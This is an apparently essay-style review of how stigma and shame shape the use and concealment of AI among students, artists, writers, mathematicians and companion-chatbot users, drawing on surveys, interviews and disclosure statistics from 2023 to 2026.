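| Students and behaviour | Reported by students about themselves | Comparison figure |
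|---|---|---|
| Chicago, any AI use | 60% | 90% (belief about peers) |
| Middlebury, regular AI use | 62.0% | 64.5% (belief about peers) |
| Dartmouth, explaining difficult concepts | 66.4% | 72.3% (belief about peers) |
| Dartmouth, drafting essays | 17.0% | 63.4% (belief about peers) |
| Laboratory experiment, drafting | 17% | 29% (logs) |
| Vietnam, cheating with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% (list experiment) |

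Middlebury students estimated what percentage of their peers used AI, which avoids the problem with asking about the "average student". The gap between their own reported use and their estimates almost disappeared. At Dartmouth, the gap was small for a respectable use of AI and very large for a disreputable one. Students hiding their own use or overestimating their classmates' use could each produce that pattern, because students have more reason to hide ghostwritten essays and also hear more stories about them.

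However, the size of the Dartmouth gap suggests overestimation. If Dartmouth students under-reported drafting as much as the students in the laboratory did, the true figure would be about 29%. If they under-reported it as much as the Vietnamese students under-reported cheating, it would be about 42%, still well short of 63%. Concealment alone could explain the gap only if almost three-quarters of the students who drafted essays with AI denied it in a survey.

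When asked directly, 87.5% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 82.7% of Middlebury students that autumn said they used AI. Chicago's 60% looks low by comparison, so its students may have been less willing to admit to using AI, as Imas believes, although they may also have used it less or understood the question differently.

### When everyone misjudges the norm

Pluralistic ignorance, in which people mistake others' public behaviour for their private views, has a well-known campus precedent. In the early 1990s the psychologists Prentice and Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were.

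Students can misjudge how much their classmates use AI as well as what they think of it, and concealment can cause errors in either direction. Suppose half a class uses a chatbot and everyone closes the tab when somebody walks past. A cautious student sees no one using it, concludes that she would be the only one, and abstains. *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024) quotes a programming student who was at first "really scared" to use AI, even though the course allowed it, for fear of overusing it and getting caught. Students in that course grew more comfortable as their peers' use became visible.

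A student in the same class who notices two open screens and reads an article about rampant cheating may instead conclude that everyone is doing it. At Dartmouth, 39.9% of undergraduates said they had to use AI on take-home work because so many of their peers did. Some Middlebury students thought bans were unfair because students who obey them have to compete with those who secretly use AI.

In experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers, reported in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents were willing to pay over 60% more if 80% used it than if 20% did. The researchers also told some parents that unrestricted AI use had lowered pupils' scores in a field experiment. This made those parents think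 worse of AI and raised the share who would prefer a world in which no student could use it from 44% to 57%, but it barely changed what they would pay.

False beliefs about classmates' AI use can harm students. If students overestimate how many others draft essays with AI, they may start doing it to keep up, which makes the belief truer. If they underestimate ordinary use, they may give up a legitimate study aid.

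Researchers can find it hard to tell whether students overestimate or underestimate their classmates' AI use. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) reports that 75% of computing students used AI for homework at least occasionally in 2024, but only half thought that at least three-quarters of their peers did. The paper treats this as underestimation. However, only 32% used it moderately or very often, while 85% believed that at least half of their peers used it for homework. If students had frequent use in mind when they answered, most of them were overestimating.

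### Students who feel ashamed and carry on

For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues interviewed 19 computing undergraduates at four US research universities between July and November 2025. Other undergraduates conducted the interviews because students might be less candid with faculty. Most of the students interviewed described hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors. They closed the tab, dimmed the screen, or switched windows when a professor walked behind them.

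Several students felt like cheats even where their instructors allowed AI. One felt "like a fraud" when using it. In one class, students shamed a teacher who had used it to come up with ideas. Another student admitted to silently judging classmates who used ChatGPT in lectures, so she avoided using it in front of strangers. Anyone who noticed her disapproval would have wrongly concluded that she didn't use it herself. Hamilton and colleagues think pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers privately think, is likely in such classrooms, though they didn't measure it.

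The interviewees mostly kept using AI. Some described a cycle of feeling ashamed, resolving to stop, and going back to it at the next deadline. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame affects how openly students use AI more than how much they use it. Their sample can't show that shame has less effect on use, because all 19 interviewees were regular users, and anyone who had quit out of shame would have been missing.

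They also warn that fear of judgement keeps some students out of office hours, when professors offer individual help. One student said she was embarrassed to need help and reluctant to go because the professor would know she was struggling, so she asked AI instead. If her account is right, shame increased her use of AI. Other students may skip office hours because a chatbot is quicker. In the 2024 Harvard survey, covered in The Decoder's *Harvard study shows LLMs are already deeply rooted in students' daily lives*, AI partly replaced office hours and required reading for a quarter of users.

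Du and He (2026) surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students for *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention*. Students who feared negative judgement more were more likely to intend to conceal their AI use. The standardised coefficient was 0.38, so a student one standard deviation higher on fear scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on intention to conceal, with the other factors held constant. Fear was higher among students who saw AI use as risky (0.34), stigmatised (0.29) or subject to unclear rules (0.18). Students who felt safe in their learning environment were less inclined to hide their use (−0.22).

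These are correlations among answers that the same people gave in one sitting, and Du and He measured intentions, not behaviour. The results show how hard it is to isolate stigma at a university, where the perceived risk includes formal penalties as well as lost respect. Such penalties seem to matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned students to imagine different course rules. Imagining a ban lowered intended AI use by 21 percentage points among men and 37 among women.

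### Should students be ashamed?

In *Have You No Shame, Sir?*, an October 2026 column in the Harvard Crimson, the undergraduate Shlomchik (2026) called for "a culture of AI shame". He had heard students in a dining hall loudly explain that Claude had done their reading, and had watched another in the library ask a model to summarise Plato while consulting a friend at the next desk. He thought too many students would be more ashamed of a C than of classmates finding out that AI had written their paper. He argued that dishonest use harms others because it empties class discussions and costs honest students their A's, and that policies against AI would not be enough without a student culture that disapproved of it.

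Hamilton and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They advise teachers to write the rules with their students and not to treat AI use as a moral failing, because shame tends to produce secrecy. Du and He also want universities to remove the stigma from appropriate use. The University of Chicago reports that Kale, who co-wrote the Chicago survey, has become more permissive in his own teaching. He describes students as trapped between needing to keep up and being told on campus that AI is bad. Imas expects the shame to fade, as it did for calculators, once courses specify where AI belongs.

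Shlomchik sees too little shame among students, while the interviewers found a great deal. Both may be right, because he noticed students who used AI openly and would have missed anyone who dimmed the screen. He also wants students to feel shame only about dishonest use, but the interviewees felt it about permitted use as well. His proposal therefore depends on whether students can limit their disapproval to dishonest use.

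In the laboratory experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test and 3.9 points higher a week later, without AI. The gains lasted for students who used AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write their essays. A norm against having AI write essays would do students little harm, but one that also made them ashamed of asking AI for an explanation could leave them knowing less.

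Students can also disapprove of careless AI use more than of AI use itself. In The University Times' *I Know I Shouldn't Use It But I Still Do* (2026), a business student at Trinity College Dublin describes begging members of her group not to paste in ChatGPT's output, or at least to have the decency to remove the bold type and headings. The second request in effect supports a norm of concealing AI use.

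### Student use from 2024 to 2026

Student use of AI has grown rapidly, which suggests that shame has not seriously checked it. At Middlebury, 9.4% of students had adopted AI for academic work before spring 2023, and 82.7% had by autumn 2024. Surveys of US college students found that 56% had used it in 2023 and 85% in 2025. Igor Chirikov's study of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities, which Kapoor describes, found that about two-thirds used generative AI in spring 2024. Two years later, Chirikov said this already felt "from a past life".

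Once nearly everyone has tried a tool, how often they use it is a better measure of adoption, and students' use of AI appears to have become more frequent too. In autumn 2024, 37% of Middlebury students used AI at least a few times a week. In spring 2026, Henricksen and Gallagher (2026) found that 84% of students at an unnamed university used it at least once a week. The thresholds and campuses differ, so the true increase could be much smaller than the gap between these figures.

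Another 2026 survey, *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education*, gives a lower estimate, with 44% of students using AI for academic purposes at least weekly and 7% never doing so. The paper suggests that some students may limit their use to avoid detection. They may also have underreported their use to the researchers. The two 2026 estimates differ by 40 points, the same spread that made Ling and colleagues suspicious of self-reports.

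Changes in honesty could also distort the trend. If students have become less ashamed of using AI since 2024, as Shlomchik's dining hall example suggests, some of the reported growth comes from students admitting to what they already did. National surveys that ask people directly have the same weakness.

Disapproval may have had more effect on what students use AI for. Even in the logs, students in the laboratory asked it for explanations about twice as often as for drafts, and only 9% of the AI users there just had it do the work. A norm against ghostwriting could explain this, but so could a wish to learn the material, since the students knew they would take a test without AI at the end of the session.

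## Artists, writers and mathematicians: professions that set their own rules

Unlike students, who mostly follow rules their teachers write, artists, novelists and mathematicians write many of their own rules. They also control rewards such as prizes, publishing contracts and places in journals, so they can do more than disapprove of a member who uses AI. In creative work, the organisers of one competition took back two awards, a publisher cancelled a novel, and viewers mocked an advert until the company withdrew it. Mathematicians took up AI very quickly in 2026, and many chose to disclose their use.

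### Withdrawn prizes, adverts and books

In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards named *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a French role-playing game, its game of the year and best debut, then took both prizes back within days. The organisers bar games made with generative AI, and they said the studio, Sandfall Interactive, had assured them when it entered the game that it had used none. Sandfall had used AI-generated images as placeholder textures. A few reached players when the game came out in April, and the studio soon replaced them.

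The organisers were therefore punishing a false declaration as well as the use of AI. The sanction was small compared with the game's success. A week earlier the game had won nine prizes at The Game Awards, a much larger ceremony with no such rule, and it had already sold millions of copies. Sandfall's director said his team had tried AI in 2022, disliked it and would make everything itself.

Fans of Larian, the Belgian studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, won a bigger change without having a prize to withhold. In December 2025 the studio's head, Swen Vincke, said that staff used generative AI to explore ideas for their next game, though no generated art would appear in it. After weeks of complaints, he announced in January that Larian would stop using the tools for concept art so that nobody could question where its art came from. He did not rule out AI for other work. Concept art was the use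 fans minded most, and they knew about it only because Vincke had told them.

Advertisers depend on customers more than on other artists. That same December, the Dutch branch of McDonald's released a Christmas advert made with AI and withdrew it after about three days of ridicule. The company called the episode a lesson as it explored how to use AI well, but did not promise to stop using it. Coca-Cola was similarly mocked for an AI-generated Christmas advert in 2024 but made another in 2025.

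Publishers have a harder job, because it is rarely clear from prose who or what wrote it. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the US edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that was first self-published, after readers said the text looked machine-written. The author denied using AI herself and blamed someone she had hired to edit the book. Juries may also miss AI-generated writing. Prospect's podcast episode *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* discusses prizes for stories that were apparently AI-generated. In fiction the heaviest sanctions may therefore fall on people who attract suspicion, some of whom may be innocent, while careful AI users escape.

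People who admit to using AI may be told that the work is not their own. On Danish television the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg, who had used AI on his autobiography, that he had not written the book himself. Bjerre (2026) disagrees with her in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*. He argues that an author is the person who can answer for a text, so authorship depends on whether the writer can still understand, evaluate and redirect the work.

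Actors' unions objected to a synthetic character rather than to a person using AI. In September 2025 the company Particle6 presented Tilly Norwood, a synthetic actress, at the Zurich Film Festival and announced that talent agencies were interested in representing her. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI in creative work, reports that the US union SAG-AFTRA declared within 48 hours that she was "not an actor". The British union Equity and many well-known performers also objected. The founder of Particle6 defended Norwood as a work of art and did not withdraw her. A union can put pressure on producers and agencies, but it cannot expel a company that makes characters with software, because the company is not a member.

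Platforms can enforce a norm more evenly, since every seller has to go through them. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned AI music in January 2026. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, has instead required developers since 2024 to declare generative AI on a game's page. In January 2026 it clarified that the rule covers what players see and hear, not AI tools that make developers more efficient. Fan communities draw a similar line. Dash (2026), in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*, describes their stigma on AI output as stringently enforced, with coding as the one broad exception.

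### What buyers do with a label

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments that varied whether a label credited art to a person or to AI. Participants valued the AI-labelled art less, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work. But rating art in an experiment costs nothing, whereas shoppers also have to weigh the price.

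Sales data are harder to interpret. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that books flagged as AI-generated from short previews got lower ratings and sold less well than other books. The researchers did the flagging, so readers may not have seen any label and may simply have disliked the books. A comparison of labelled and unlabelled games on Steam would have the same weakness, because a studio that uses AI to generate its art probably also has less money for everything else.

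Price appears to matter a great deal when customers order pictures for their own use. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) compares orders for anime-style art with orders in other styles on a large Chinese commissioning platform, before and after the sudden leak of an image generator that was good at anime. It reports that average prices fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%.

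Those figures can't all be ordinary percentages, since a 64% price cut and 121% more orders would reduce revenue by about a fifth. They fit almost exactly as changes in logarithms (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57), which would mean that prices roughly halved, orders more than tripled and revenue grew by about three-quarters. On either reading, customers bought far more once the pictures were cheaper. Established artists on this platform kept most of the market and gained the most, contrary to the common fear that AI drives them out.

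Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace that began to admit AI-generated images. Total sales rose, but the AI images crowded out sellers who didn't use the technology. In the book market, AI titles have taken revenue and top ranks from human authors because there are so many of them, whatever their quality. Fans can boycott a widely discussed game, but they have much less influence over thousands of cheap titles that nobody discusses.

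### Public refusal and private use

Woodbridge and O'Hare note that 86% of the 16,000 creators surveyed in eight countries by Adobe, which sells design software, said they used generative AI. They compare this with the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, where 88% of those who replied through its online portal wanted AI companies to license creative work in every case. Only 3% backed the government's preferred plan, which would have let companies use work unless its owner opted out.

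Both numbers are probably too high. Adobe builds generative AI into its products, and its "creators" may include many people who don't make a living from their art. The consultation attracted people who cared enough to reply. Even if the numbers are accurate, they aren't evidence of hypocrisy, because an illustrator can use AI to extend a background and still believe that the company owes her money for training on her drawings. If both percentages came from the same group of people, at least 74% of them would have given both answers.

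These cases do show that public statements are a poor guide to practice. Creative workers have good reason to keep quiet about AI use that their fans would punish. Dash thinks shame rarely stops people from using the platforms and mostly just makes them "quieter about it". Larian is a partial counterexample, since it did give up one use. But Sandfall's generated textures came to light only after players had seen them in the game, and a studio that removed its placeholders before release would have run much less risk of discovery.

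### How disclosure spread in mathematics

Mathematicians had little time to develop a norm. In the spring of 2026 few mentioned AI in their papers, and by autumn AI was solving some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The table is only approximate because its shares of papers that acknowledge AI use come from different counts.

| Papers | Share acknowledging AI use |
|---|---|
| Mathematics preprints, April 2026 | 4% |
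| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | 25% |
| Preprints in two branches of mathematics, mid-September 2026 | 40% |
| New mathematics papers, late November 2026 | about half |
| Biology preprints | 17% |

The April and August figures come from Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, published by the research group Epoch AI. She also found that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The biology figure comes from her *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, and the November estimate comes from a Quanta Magazine article on authorship. A rising share can mean that more mathematicians use AI, that more of them admit it, or both.

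For five days in September, Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University opened every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) sorts the 152 papers by what they said about AI. Authors reported using AI for the mathematics in 53 papers, and only for things like language or figures in 8. In another 6 they stated that they had used no AI, and the remaining 85 papers did not mention it.

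Then he emailed every paper's authors, about 300 people, politely asking them to add a statement or congratulating them if they already had one. He had received 33 replies by the time he published his results, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised, and some refused to name the model they had used. A friendly email from a colleague is about the mildest sanction there is, but people who get one know that someone is checking and expects an answer.

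De Bie also asked people who had used no AI to say so. The 85 papers with no statement about AI use could come from authors who hadn't used a chatbot or from authors who were hiding that they had. If all the non-users declared themselves, a missing statement would look like an admission, and authors who had used AI would have little to gain by staying silent.

Earlier evidence from computer science suggests that researchers who used AI often did not disclose it. Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* cites an analysis of 950,000 papers in which an estimated 9–16% of those from 2023 and 2024 had AI help and fewer than 3% disclosed it. That would mean at most a third of users disclosed their use.

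In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met in Leiden, and a working group then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It asks mathematicians to include a section disclosing the tools they used and to make a special effort to credit the human work behind an AI's ideas. Under the declaration, human authors alone remain responsible for errors. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

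In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed AI statements, and he opens the essay with his own. Springer, a large academic publisher, told the editors of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year.

The declaration tells mathematicians to consider whether to use AI tools at all, and The Next Web quotes one signatory, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, as working on his ideas "without use of AI". Mathematicians who use AI heavily can also say so openly. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking models to find references, write code and try to prove things, and having other models look for mistakes before he reads the argument critically himself. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. A successful novelist seems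 unlikely to say the same about letting a machine write whole chapters.

### Credit and purpose

Now that AI use is more or less in the open, mathematicians have argued about who deserves the credit. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) proposes that OpenAI should count as an author when it solves a problem with a model that only it can use. Once OpenAI releases the model, the model becomes a tool, and a researcher who solves a problem with it need only disclose its role. The blog tests this with the case of a student who secretly pastes a collaborator's emails into ChatGPT and sends back the replies. In the blog's view, the student should be removed as an author, but it would still feel strange for the collaborator to be the only one.

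The Leiden working group decided that credit belongs to humans and should never go to an automated system. Some mathematicians declined to sign the group's statement because they think a system that produces a valid proof can sometimes deserve authorship. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in group member Michael Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, responds that the clause is a political position and was not meant as a deduction from an abstract concept of the author.

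Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would go further and give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the mathematician did that part by hand. This is harsh on people who enjoy careful calculation, but it removes the reason to hide AI use that a penalty would create, because the routine steps earn no credit either way. Assessors would have to agree on what a standard tool can do, and in 2026 the tools' abilities changed every few weeks.

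In September 2026 the argument turned to the purpose of mathematics. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions about the equations of fluid flow. About a week later, 25 Fields Medalists issued a joint statement (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*), which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

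The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them was always a stand-in for understanding. A human proof usually came with new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and taught. The medallists write that companies often rush to announce results, with no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They worry that a stream of true-or-false answers could leave students with fewer problems to learn on and ideas with nobody to develop them.

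*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI, reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September. One of the responses came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections "will not age well". He pointed out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, explained on his blog why he hadn't signed.

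That autumn mathematicians also showed they could impose a sanction. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, hoping for perhaps $50,000, and got the full amount, which OpenAI then matched. An open letter against the event quickly gathered thousands of signatures. The signatories feared that AI companies would take credit for the students' work and that the event would produce many poor papers.

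Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts what followed. Terence Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov brought the organisers and their critics together. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. A graduate student who had signed the letter suggested looking for new proofs of old results, and the organisers adopted the idea. Teams would still get their 40 hours, and some would then spend two months improving their work with mentors. The protest changed the event's purpose and its funders, but the protesters did not ask anyone to give up AI. Roughly 2,000 people had applied to take part, about as many as had signed the letter.

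AI companies still have a part in setting the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI are co-funding a $15 million Simons Foundation programme that will support workshops on standards for AI in mathematics (Torres, 2026, *No. 031*).

### Why mathematicians disclose and artists refuse

Income explains part of the difference. An illustrator sells pictures one at a time, so a cheaper picture competes directly with hers. A university pays a mathematician a salary that doesn't fall when somebody else proves a theorem. Mathematicians do fear for their jobs. The Oxford professor András Juhász admits to this fear in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), and the Leiden group thinks that students and early-career researchers have the most to lose. But refusing AI does little to protect mathematicians, because a rival may publish the result first. An illustrator who refuses can at least sell to clients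 who want human work.

Anger about training data is a weaker explanation for the difference, because mathematicians share it. The Leiden group accuses developers of exploiting licences written before AI and sometimes breaking copyright, and it wants no training on mathematicians' work without consent. But mathematicians and artists lose different things. Mathematicians give their papers away and their careers depend on recognition, so a paper that discloses its AI tools and credits the sources of its ideas returns some of what the AI took. Labelling a picture as AI-generated pays nothing to the illustrators whose work went into it. Disclosure therefore repairs much less of the harm in art than in mathematics, where it repairs enough to work as a compromise.

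The last difference is whether anyone can check the result. A reader can test a proof without trusting whoever found it, and software can check one written in a formal language. But the Leiden group warns that AI produces plausible arguments that are wrong, and that a formal proof may not match the theorem that humans think it proves. According to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, AI-written papers are inundating many journals. These problems are reasons to disclose AI use, since a referee who knows which lemma came from a model can check it most carefully.

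Companies disclose less than they expect individual authors to. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden working group, complained about the delay to Scientific American.

Nobody can check a novel for correctness, and for many readers part of its value lies in who wrote it. People in the labelling experiments valued the same art less when they believed a machine had made it. Programming, which Dash treats as an exception among the creative fields, is closer to mathematics because people can run a program to see whether it works. But the Fields medallists' complaint doesn't fit this division well. If the purpose of a proof is human understanding, a correct proof that nobody has thought through lacks something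 that software cannot verify. Mathematicians who take that view have a reason to refuse AI much like an artist's.

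## Companion AI: private use and public ridicule

Companion AI is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, emotional support or romance. Most of this use happens alone, on a phone, and needs nobody's approval, whereas novelists and mathematicians have to get their work past editors, juries and referees. When other people learn of it, they may decide that the user is lonely, deluded or unable to get on with human beings, which is a harsher judgment than laziness.

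Some kinds of AI companion are easier to notice than others. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI are made for talking to invented personalities, so anyone who spots the icon can guess what it is for. Someone who confides in ChatGPT about a divorce looks no different from someone asking it for a recipe. The Friend pendant, a microphone on a cord that listens throughout the day and sends comments to its wearer's phone, is worn in full view. If the toy model of open and hidden use is right, stigma should reduce use of the pendant most and use of general chatbots for emotional support least.

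### How many people use AI for company

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of US adults who use AI in this way ranges from 4% to 27%. The lowest figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots "for companionship" and, separately, "for emotional support or advice". Young adults in the survey were the most likely to use chatbots for support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

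The highest figure comes from a poll by Elon University with The Washington Post. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts people who use AI to share their thoughts, ask for personal advice, discuss their feelings, ease loneliness, act out scenarios, chat romantically or amuse themselves. The figure from a July 2025 AP-NORC poll is in between.

Figures for teenagers vary even more. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which a large majority of US teenagers had tried an AI companion. Pew's survey of teenagers, covered in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026), gives much lower numbers. *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the main results of a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young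 people around the world.

| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, February 2026 | Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| US adults, February 2026 | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| US adults under 30, February 2026 | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 20% |
| US adults, July 2025 | Uses AI for companionship | 16% |
| US adults, May 2026 | Uses AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including amusement | 27% |
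| US teenagers, report of February 2026 | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| US teenagers, 2025 | Has used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| US teenagers, 2025 | Uses an AI companion at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Young people worldwide, report of November 2026 | Has an AI companion | 33% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differing definitions. Elon's 27% includes people who ask a chatbot for silly limericks. Only a third of that group, about 9% of adults, considered the AI a friend, which is close to the 10% in Pew's survey who used chatbots for emotional support. Common Sense Media's 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion once and never went back.

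Both surveys used the word "companionship", so that word doesn't explain the gap between Pew's 4% and AP-NORC's 16%. Pew asked only the 49% of adults who had said they used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". A Replika user who didn't think of Replika as that sort of product would have answered no and never been asked about companionship. This can't account for much of the gap, though, since only 3% of adults said they used Character.ai, in a question that didn't depend on the earlier answer. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, which may have brought in people who chat to a smart speaker.

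Shame may also lower the figures, as it seems to among students. More than twice as many people said yes to "emotional support or advice" as to "companionship". One reason may be that saying yes to companionship comes closer to admitting loneliness, though advice is also a much broader category.

In Gallup's survey of young people, at least 79% of those with an AI companion also had a strong in-person friendship, contrary to the stereotype of the friendless user. About 33% of respondents had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the 7% without one had an AI companion, 26% of the sample would have had both, which is 79% of those with an AI companion.

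### What other people think of it

In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 U.S. adults, 39% said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17% (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people, a third of them "a lot".

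The 33% who answered "a lot" are counted as a share of all adults, and they make up nearly half of those who expect weaker bonds. Most people already think there is something to worry about.

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, but 49% of them say that chatbots do more harm than good to people who use them for loneliness (Pew Research Center, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). The toy model assumed that the sanction shrinks as more people adopt, but among young adults, wider use has so far coincided with wider doubt. Some may have formed their view from their own experience or from watching a friend.

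People can think a chatbot hurts its user without thinking less of the user, and many respondents probably felt concern rather than contempt. But pity can stigmatise too, and someone may hide their chatbot use from a worried sister as carefully as from a mocking colleague.

An experiment could separate these reactions, as researchers have done with office emails. It would describe the same person, with the same job and number of friends, and vary only whether they confide in a chatbot, a diary or a friend. Confiding in a diary, like confiding in a chatbot, involves no other person. If observers rated the diarist as highly as the person who confided in a friend and marked down only the chatbot user, they would be objecting to AI and not to solitude. The description would need to include the number of friends because observers might otherwise assume the chatbot user had none and mark them down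 for that. Gallup's figures suggest that this assumption would often be wrong.

### Does ridicule keep people away?

Few people who avoid chatbots cite fear of being judged as a reason. Gottfried and colleagues asked the 2,502 non-users in Pew's February survey about five reasons for not using them. "I think others will judge me for using them" was a major reason for 3% and a minor one for 11%, while 85% said it was not a reason. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54% and distrust of the answers for 45%.

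The 14% could be too low, because people may not like to admit that they care what others think. The bigger limitation is that the question covers every kind of chatbot. The people most likely to show an effect of stigma on companion AI are those who happily use ChatGPT at work but would be ashamed to tell it about their loneliness. Pew didn't ask them the question because they already use chatbots.

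Volpato and colleagues recruited 24 adults, most of them young and living in the UK, who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. Thirteen described stigma or conflict with other people over their use. One spoke of "quite harsh judgement from others" who didn't understand why someone might turn to a chatbot character for support.

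Another participant, whom the study calls Leigh, said it could feel "kind of stupid speaking to a robot about your feelings", and imagined how embarrassing it would be if anyone saw. Leigh had adopted other people's view and applied it in private, which is how a norm can work even when nobody sees or punishes the behavior. The embarrassment still didn't stop the habit, which had become almost automatic after six months.

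Fear of judgement also pushed people towards AI. Seventeen of the 24 valued it partly because it couldn't judge them or pass on what they said, much like the student who asked a chatbot for help because she was embarrassed to go to office hours. People who fear being judged for their problems may worry less about being judged for using a chatbot, particularly if nobody knows they use one.

Volpato and colleagues' study can't show how many people stigma deters, because everyone in it was a frequent user. It also excluded people taking mental health medication, some of whom may have more to lose or gain. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, acknowledges that stigma may have influenced who took part and what they were willing to share.

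### Secrecy and sympathetic company

Users of romantic companions more often describe hiding their use than giving it up. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one young adult felt ashamed after watching videos that mocked people who use AI for emotional support. Commenters wrote that such people turn to AI because no one loves them, which made the participant wonder whether the relationship was all right. Another participant thought the worst part of having an AI partner was not being able to tell anyone.

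*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) uses the term "closeted intimacy" for users who hid their AI relationships from friends and family for fear of being called delusional. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) told their adult children the AI was for business. The lie was easy to maintain because using a general chatbot looks much like work. The same study includes at least six people who had a human partner as well as an AI one, and for them discovery could have worse consequences than ridicule.

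*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people stop using AI companions. Participants who noticed harms from their companion kept using it, but they set limits for themselves, chose carefully whom to tell, and resigned themselves to the risk to their data because they valued the conversations. Stigma changed what they disclosed and to whom. People who had quit were probably less likely to volunteer for interviews about AI companionship, so the study can't rule out that others did.

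Some users look for people who approve of their AI relationships. Reddit's main forum for these relationships, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, opened in December 2024 and had more than 27,000 members by the following summer. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts. Members introduced their partners, shared pictures of themselves as a couple, and grieved when a software update changed a companion's personality, and some wore wedding rings. Members also defended one another against ridicule.

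The posts mention reduced loneliness and other benefits far more than harm. But top-ranked posts are the ones that members liked, so they reflect what the group rewards as much as what its members experience. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to classify the posts, and its labels had only moderate agreement with a second model's. Still, people writing under pseudonyms may be more candid than they would be with a pollster.

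As public interest grew, participants in *Large Language Lovers* increasingly preferred private or invitation-only forums because they expected harassment on open ones. Ridicule therefore seems to move some users out of public view even online. This gives critics a less accurate picture of users, since they hear from the ones who don't mind being mocked.

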